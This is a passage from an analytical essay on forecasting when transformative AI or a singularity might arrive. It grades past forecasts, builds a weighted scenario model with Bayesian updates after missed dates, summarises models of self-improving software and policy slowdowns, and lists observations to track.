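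Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he includes his own misses, as well as his forecast that the leading companies would reach $225 billion of revenue by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. He also explains two of his mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%, because the score doubles.

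The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Mathematicians haven't formally validated the solution, and doing so could take years, but Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

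That answer is also hard to reconcile with the survey's date for machines doing every task, which was 2042. "Every task" presumably includes a mathematician's work, so the researchers put one of the tasks 12 years later than all of them together. Different people may have answered the two questions, but the mismatch is a good reason not to treat 2042 as a careful estimate.

Forecasts about the economy did better. Most people expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. If we graded only those forecasts, the cautious forecasters would have a good record.

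### AI 2027 and Amodei's forecast

*AI 2027* was unusual in making many specific predictions that anyone could grade later. Its authors estimated that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Todd puts the figure at 70–90%, which would make it one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

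In the scenario, AI systems come close to automating all programming in early 2027, as AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* describes. That is about 22 months after the authors published it in April 2025. We can see what each pace would do to that date:

- At 90% of the pace, it takes 24 months and arrives in spring 2027.
- At 75%, it takes 29 months and arrives in autumn 2027.
- At 65%, it takes 34 months and arrives in early 2028.

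The disagreement over the grade therefore shifts the forecast by less than a year. A larger uncertainty is that the grade covers only the early part of the scenario, when AI was improving in familiar ways. The scenario's distinctive claim is that AI research then speeds up enough to go from automated programming to superintelligence in about a year, and events in 2025 could not test that.

The scenario comes closer to testing it with its prediction that AI would make software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. If the estimates drawn from METR's study of Anthropic are right, AI was speeding up progress by at least that much by October 2026. But nobody measured the speedup well enough at the start of the year to tell whether the prediction was on time.

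In January 2025, Amodei forecast 2026 or 2027 as the most likely date, so his forecast isn't due until the end of 2027. 2026 now looks wrong, given how much Anthropic's AI still depended on people when METR studied it in the autumn. Suppose he had given the two years together a 60% chance, split evenly. If 2026 passes without the event, 2027 has 30 of the remaining 70 percentage points, so the chance of the event by the end of 2027 falls from 60% to 43%. He could reasonably put it higher, because AI also improved faster in 2026 than most people expected.

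We could also apply Todd's rule that things take up to three times as long as company leaders expect. The end of 2027 was three years away when Amodei made his forecast, so tripling that gives nine years, or the start of 2034, at the latest. This is a rough guess, because the rule is based on six-month forecasts and may not hold for three-year ones.

### How forecasters have revised their dates

A forecaster who learns something should change the date, though critics often treat a change as a failure. We therefore learn more from the pattern of changes than from their number. If we can predict which way somebody's next revision will go, they should have made it already, so revisions in both directions are a better sign than a long series in one direction.

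By this standard, the AI Futures forecasters look fairly good. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to December 2030 between early 2024 and January 2026, then moved earlier during 2026. Erdil's date for AI that can do any remote job moved from about 2063 to about 2045 between November 2023 and April 2025. That change is much bigger in years but similar in proportion, since Erdil's expected wait halved while Kokotajlo's grew from about three years to about five. The gap between their dates shrank from some 36 years to about 15, though their definitions differ a little.

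Metaculus forecasts of when AGI will arrive mostly moved earlier. A graph in Ord's essay for Forethought shows the average wait falling from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period, which brought the forecast date forward by about 40 years. One or two big surprises could explain this shift, but the forecasters may also have reacted too slowly to each new result. By July 2026, the site's date for the first general AI system had moved somewhat later, to October 2032, a little over six years away.

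The AI Impacts survey shows the same one-sided pattern, with its date for every task moving earlier in each new round since 2016. Another move earlier is therefore a little more likely, but expecting the pattern to continue for long means assuming that researchers never learn from it.

### How much a benchmark record tells us about a singularity

Armstrong and Sotala list the conditions under which experts tend to judge well. The most important is quick feedback, and it also helps if the task is repetitive and can be broken into smaller parts. Benchmark forecasts meet these conditions fairly well, but forecasts of a singularity meet hardly any, because the event would happen once and nobody has seen it before.

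A benchmark record is still some evidence if the two kinds of forecast imply different benchmark results. Suppose a reader initially thinks a near-term view and a long-run view are equally likely to be right.

1. If the near-term view gave the recent results a 60% chance and the long-run view gave them 20%, the results are three times as likely on the near-term view. The reader should now give it a 75% chance.
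2. If the long-run view gave them 45%, because its supporters also expected benchmarks to rise quickly, the near-term view goes up to only 57%.

The first case fits people who predicted a late date because they expected low scores. Erdil's position is closer to the second. He doesn't rely on benchmarks, so high scores alone don't refute him.

How we correct for the error also matters. METR's 80% horizon reached three hours, eight months earlier than most of the forecasters Todd discusses expected. If we take eight months off the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050 for AGI, it becomes 2049. But if the forecasters answered in about August 2025, the horizon reached three hours in half the time they expected. Halving the panel's wait of 24 years brings the median forward to 2038. Halving the wait assumes that the panel underestimates all progress towards AGI by the same factor,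 including the parts that no benchmark measures. I think some proportional correction is justified, though probably less than the full halving.

Several accurate benchmark forecasts are also weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because such forecasts tend to succeed or fail together. If AI improves quickly, anyone who expected fast progress will be right about mathematics, programming and revenue at once. Five correct forecasts may then be little better evidence than one, and they don't show that the forecaster understands why progress was fast or when it will stop.

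### Incentives and selection

People who publicly predict when AI will arrive are a biased sample of those who have thought about the question. Those who expect it soon have more reason to write about it. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar groups and found that the surveys gave later dates in about half the cases, typically by around a decade. The comparison is rough because the groups were small and hard to match, but dates collected from interviews and blog posts are likely to be earlier than those experts as a whole would give.

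Company leaders also have money at stake. Predicting a near date helps them raise funds and recruit staff, which is a good reason to suspect their forecasts. But if this had biased them badly, their errors would have been large, and they were small over the 18 months that Todd graded. Company leaders also know about results that their companies haven't published. It seems best to give their forecasts for the next year real weight and to trust them much less about anything further away, where they have no private results to help them.

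Incentives can distort distant forecasts too. Armstrong and Sotala mention the theory that people like to predict AI in 15 to 25 years because that makes their work seem important, and nobody can prove them wrong during their current career. A researcher who gives a date of 2045 may be sincere, but will face almost no consequences for being wrong.

Finally, we tend to hear about the forecasts that came true. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted AI's success in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for being right. But if 32 people each made five yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin, we would expect one of them to get all five right by luck, and journalists would be more likely to interview that person about the singularity than any of the others.

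## Combine the tests into probabilities by year and choose what to watch

Trends, models of the feedback loop and track records are all consistent with both near and distant dates. Because a single year can't express that range, we use a mixture of several scenarios, giving each a weight and estimating how likely a singularity is by each year in each scenario.

Suppose the event is AI that can do all white-collar work, and the forecast starts at the end of 2026. The weights and hazard rates here are illustrative guesses:

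- **Accelerating loop (weight 40%).** AI takes over AI research and keeps speeding it up. The hazard rate is 39% a year.
- **Steady trend until computing slows (30%).** AI improves at its recent pace until about 2030. The hazard rate is 14% a year through 2030 and 4.5% after that.
- **Long wait (30%).** Some obstacle holds AI back that more computing and better coding don't remove. The hazard rate is 3% a year.

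| Chance of the event by the end of | Accelerating loop | Steady trend | Long wait | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 39% | 14% | 3% | 21% |
| 2028 | 63% | 26% | 6% | 35% |
| 2030 | 86% | 45% | 11% | 51% |
| 2032 | 95% | 50% | 17% | 58% |
| 2036 | 99% | 59% | 26% | 65% |
| 2046 | almost 100% | 74% | 46% | 76% |

The total passes 50% around the end of 2030, so a newspaper would report this forecast as "2030". That leaves out the 21% chance for 2027 and the 24% chance that the event comes after 2046 or never.

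### What a missed date changes

Now suppose the end of 2032 arrives and the event hasn't happened. In the accelerating loop, only 5% of possible histories get that far without the event. The figure is 50% for the steady trend and 83% for the long wait. The new weights follow from Bayes' rule:

1. Multiply each weight by the share of histories that survive. This gives 40% × 5% = 2%, 30% × 50% = 15% and 30% × 83% = 25%.
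2. Add them up. The total is 42%, which was the chance of getting to 2033 without the event.
3. Divide each result by the total. The accelerating loop now has a weight of 5%, the steady trend 36% and the long wait 59%.

The forecaster has kept the same three cases and changed only their weights, which moves her median from the end of 2030 to about 2050. She still gives the event about a 20% chance of happening in the next five years, although critics would probably say that she had pushed the date back by 20 years.

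The missed date makes the long wait more probable, because an early arrival was unlikely in that case. Every other case in which an early arrival was unlikely also becomes more probable, so the missed date doesn't favour 2045 over 2060, or over never. It also doesn't show which obstacle held AI back.

A single missed year changes the probabilities much less. If 2027 passes without the event, the probability of the accelerating loop falls from 40% to 31%, and that of the long wait rises from 30% to 37%. The starting weights also still matter years later. Someone who starts with 70% on the accelerating loop, 20% on the steady trend and 10% on the long wait would give the long wait only 38% if the event still hadn't happened by the end of 2032.

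### From an explosion date to a distribution

A constant hazard rate of 39% is a crude description of an accelerating loop. Li and colleagues model the loop more carefully, building on the growth equation with the returns ratio *r*. In their model, separate improvements arrive at random times, whereas in the original equation software improves smoothly, so the explosion has one exact date. Each improvement multiplies the software's quality by some factor and, if *r* is above 1, makes the next one arrive sooner on average.

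In this model, an explosion is certain if *r* is above 1 and impossible otherwise. Randomness doesn't change that, but it can shift the date a lot, depending on the size of the improvements. The table uses an *r* of 1.39 and measures time from the day AI takes over all the research.

| Each improvement makes software better by | Average time to the explosion | 90% of cases fall between | Chance within 12 months |
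|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 and 17.9 months | almost none |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 and 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 and 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9 and 57.0 months | 20% |

Waits that are shorter and longer than expected mostly cancel out if progress consists of many small improvements, but if it depends on a few breakthroughs, a single late one can delay everything by a year or more.

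The forecast's relative uncertainty stays the same as the explosion gets closer. If each improvement doubles the quality of software, the time left at every stage is on average 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and in 90% of cases between 2.1 and 7.1 times. A government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time therefore has to start while the doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In the worked example, the doubling time is already down to 4.5 months when AI takes over, so the government has to start before then.

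### Why a few explosions take decades

Uncertainty about *r* spreads the dates out much further. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a probability distribution for *r* that matches the interval estimated for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). Under this distribution, *r* has a 74% chance of being above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, but the wait is more than five years in 15% of cases and more than ten in 7%.

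These slow cases come from values of *r* just above 1. In the smooth version of the model, the wait is inversely proportional to *r* − 1, so halving *r* − 1 doubles the wait.

| *r* | Wait until the explosion |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months |
| 1.39 | 17 months |
| 1.1 | 5.4 years |
| 1.05 | 10.7 years |
| 1.01 | 54 years |

(The wait at 1.39 is 17 months instead of 19 because the 4.5-month doubling time here describes the growth rate at the start, and growth speeds up before the first doubling is complete.)

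Any distribution that includes values of *r* just above 1 will include some very long waits. With this one, the chance of waiting longer than a given time is about 8.7 months divided by that time when the time is long, which gives 3.6% for 20 years and 1.4% for 50 years. These chances shrink so slowly that the average wait is infinite, even though every case with *r* above 1 ends in an explosion. A forecaster should therefore quote the median and the tail rather than the average.

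The 17-month median also excludes the cases in which *r* is 1 or less and no explosion ever comes. Including them raises the median to about 27 months. Both medians count from the point when AI has taken over all the research, so a forecaster has to add either one to a separate estimate of that date.

Li and colleagues say that their numbers illustrate theorems and are not forecasts of AI development. This caution is justified because their model leaves out computing and data, and nobody has measured how large a typical improvement is. The chosen distribution for *r* matters even more. If a shortage of computing for experiments divides *r* by three, as in Ho and Whitfill's weighting, the probability that *r* is above 1 under the same distribution falls to about 0.3%.

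### How late an acceleration becomes visible

Someone who doubts the accelerating loop might prefer to wait until it shows up in the data. Li and colleagues calculate how long that would take under very favourable conditions. In their model, an observer records how long each improvement takes. Either improvements arrive at a constant average rate, or each one speeds up the next by a known factor. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer must decide which is true, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

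| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Share of the expected time still left | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 60% | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 33% | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 9% | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 1% | 8 days |

If each improvement makes the software twice as good, the observer needs nine improvements, because the error rate is still 6.4% after eight. After nine, the software is 512 times as good as at the start, and 91% of the expected time has passed. If each improvement is 1%, the observer can tell before the software is four times as good, with most of the expected time remaining.

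Smaller improvements help because there are more of them to time. If each one speeds up research by an eighth as much, the observer needs only about four times as many, which together cover about half as much of the acceleration. These approximations become exact as the improvements get very small.

A real observer doesn't know the exact starting rate, and Li and colleagues think, but haven't proved, that this alone raises the number of improvements needed by about 60%. The observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration would be or when it would begin. It is also unclear what counts as one improvement. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model. They formed 372 groups of related results, and the maintainers withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, so an observer could have counted 722, 719 or 372 ideas.

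Real observers also have other evidence, such as interviews with researchers and records of which tasks AI does. METR used both to estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff employee-like access to its offices and researchers. In the magazine, Ajeya Cotra said she thinks the debate most needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". If progress comes in large steps, public benchmark scores alone may not settle the question until little time is left to act on the answer.

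### Ord's case for broad timelines

If the uncertainty will last until shortly before the event, people have to plan with it, as Toby Ord argues in his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*. He thinks we should have a wide distribution rather than short or long timelines, for two reasons. Well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range has to assume most of the others are wrong. And many forecasters known for a particular date have wide distributions themselves. Ord suggests that simply mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable choice.

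Earlier in 2026, he gave 2038 as his own median for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval ran from three to 100 years away.

Ord warns against two ways of misusing such a wide range. An official might pick the most convenient date because experts consider it possible. Ord compares this to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Or the official might wait for the uncertainty to go away, which would leave time only for hasty measures.

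He recommends preparing somewhat more for early dates than their probability would justify, because the world would be least ready for them. But he thinks people who work on AI risk undervalue slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect. He gave transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. With the illustrative mixture, which gives its event a 55% chance by the end of 2031, the book keeps 45%. The book could still be worthwhile if the alternatives are less than half as good.

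Plans for late dates also have to work in a different world. Ord suggests that by 2035 other companies may lead the field, China may have caught up in chips, and the public may have much stronger opinions about AI. He advises against saying things now that would discredit people if 2027 passes quietly. The warnings of November 2026 make this a real danger. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people within six months. If no such disaster happens by May 2027, many people will say he was wrong, although he never said it was likely.

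Part of the disagreement that Ord's argument relies on comes from forecasters dating different events, so mixing their published dates makes the distribution wider than their views justify. Their evidence also differs in quality, so counting them equally gives too much weight to forecasters whose reasons have already proved wrong.

Another objection to the conclusion about slow projects is that early dates may deserve most of the effort, even with a wide distribution. Fewer people are working on the problem now, today's companies and governments are easier to plan for than those of 2040, and a hurried transition is more dangerous. Work aimed at 2028 may also still be useful in 2040, while a project that finishes in 2036 is useless if the event comes in 2028. This is a good argument about how one person should spend the next year, but it is weaker as a plan for everyone, because each additional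 person working on the same urgent problems probably adds less, and some useful work has to start early.

A wide distribution is also hard to prove wrong. Ord's interval of three to 100 years leaves out very little, so his forecast is useful mainly if he also gives probabilities for shorter periods. The interval implies one of these, a 10% chance within three years.

### Adding deliberate slowdowns

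Unlike Ord's distribution, many near-term forecasts depend on a condition. Lifland and colleagues say a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". To turn this into an unconditional forecast, we need to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how it would change the date.

If "likely" means a 60% chance spread evenly over 2027, or five percentage points a month, a three-month delay moves 15 points into 2028 and leaves 45% in 2027. The probability of each case is again a guess.

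| Case | Chance of this case | Chance of the AI researcher in 2027 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 55% | 60% | 33% |
| Three-month delay | 30% | 45% | 13.5% |
| Pause that lasts beyond 2027 | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 46.5% |

With these guesses, an event that is likely on the stated condition becomes slightly less likely than not.

Events in 2026 make short delays believable. Anthropic's chief executive called in September for the industry to slow down, and the company acted on that call in November. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it postponed the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security, and is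 moving more than 100 others.

At five percentage points a month, six weeks would lower the chance for 2027 by 7.5 points. The real effect is probably smaller, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments and no other company has to wait for it.

Anthropic's chief executive also wants the law to limit the speed of self-improvement, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Chinese edition of a UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, describes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to improve the next one. If we add 90 days to each three-month round in the growth equation with *r* = 1.39, we estimate that a thousandfold improvement in software takes about 37 months after full automation instead of 28. That delay is useful, but it wouldn't turn a near-term forecast into a long-run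 one unless the regulator extended the wait.

Moving research effort to safety could have a larger effect. In Li and colleagues' model, a company that always keeps half its AI workforce on other work takes 2.6 times as long to reach the explosion. If the share doing other work keeps growing, reaching 47% when software is ten times as good and 85% when it is a thousand times as good, growth is only exponential and there is no explosion.

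A long pause looks much less likely than a short delay. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), calling on the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. They say that these tools don't exist yet and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. UA.News reports that an agreement between competitors to slow down could count as an illegal cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limits as safety methods improve, but it hasn't said what would happen to a company that broke them.

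The White House accord does little to change this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the accord's first deadlines, which cover auditors, internal controls and board committees. None of them limits how fast a company may develop AI, though auditors could make a later limit easier to enforce.

Slowdowns also affect what we can learn from a missed date. If governments stopped all the relevant work throughout 2027, the event would not happen in any case of the mixture, so the weights would stay at 40%, 30% and 30%. A short delay is harder to interpret. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2028, the forecasters could call Anthropic's delay a substantial slowdown, and critics could disagree. They would do better to agree now on how many months of delay count as substantial.

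A one-year pause hardly matters for a date such as 2045. But an international agreement that governments kept renewing could delay AI for decades. A forecast that the singularity is decades away could then come true even if the feedback loop is strong and there are no technical obstacles.

### Observations to write down in advance

Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, but wishes the company had also predicted what would happen before then. Intermediate predictions let us adjust a forecast before its date arrives. They work best if the forecaster writes down beforehand how each result would change the forecast.

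The April revision by Kokotajlo and colleagues shows why. Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change removes 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or about six months at his new rate. He may be right, but nobody could have calculated that change from the trend in advance.

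Forecasts can also rest on measures that currently conflict. By July 2026, the AI Futures Project found that measurable progress was running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speedup from AI's help was five months ahead of the scenario. If that speedup is real and lasts, the other measures should start to catch up in 2027.

Another number to follow is how much faster AI makes programmers. In August, Lifland and colleagues explained that they extrapolate the speedup minus 1, so a rise from 1.5 times to 2 times counts as a doubling, from 0.5 to 1. For real research tasks, Naam follows OpenAI's 80% time horizon, which was about 16 minutes in October 2026. In a year, it would reach about two hours if it doubled every four months, but only 25 minutes at its recent pace.

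| Observation | By when | Which forecasts it would raise or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Companies hire outside auditors and adopt minimum internal controls | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Meeting the deadlines barely changes any date. Missing them makes an enforced slowdown less likely, which slightly raises the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. |
| Anthropic starts its postponed training run | January 2027 | A further delay lowers the chance for 2027 and moves it to 2028 or later. Dates after 2040 hardly change. |
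| Anthropic publishes its own analysis of how much AI speeds up its research | Early 2027 | A speedup of 1.7 or more, with data that others can check, raises near-term forecasts. A speedup near 1.2 lowers them, especially the one for 2027. |
| Someone grades *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2026 | Early 2027 | A pace of 100% or more raises forecasts for 2027 to 2029. A pace near 65% lowers them. |
| OpenAI reports its 80% time horizon on a stable mix of real research tasks | October 2027 | Two hours or more raises near-term forecasts. Less than half an hour raises later dates such as Erdil's. |
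| A superhuman AI researcher arrives | End of 2027 | Its arrival brings forward most dates for later AI milestones. Its absence without a slowdown lowers forecasts that rely on an accelerating loop. |
| The computing used in the largest training runs grows much more slowly | 2031 | If AI still can't do all white-collar work, this lowers the hazard rate for the 2030s and moves the median much later. Continued fast growth raises dates in the early 2030s. |
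| AI can do all white-collar work | End of 2032 | Its absence without a slowdown raises the long wait in the illustrative mixture from 30% to 59%. |
| Software doublings get shorter while the supply of computing stays fixed | Within about 18 months of full automation | Shorter doublings raise forecasts of an explosion within a few years. Longer ones suggest an *r* below 1 and raise dates decades away. |
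| Healthy people use brain implants that improve their thinking | 2035 | If nobody does, Kurzweil's 2045 becomes less likely. Forecasts for AI itself don't change. |
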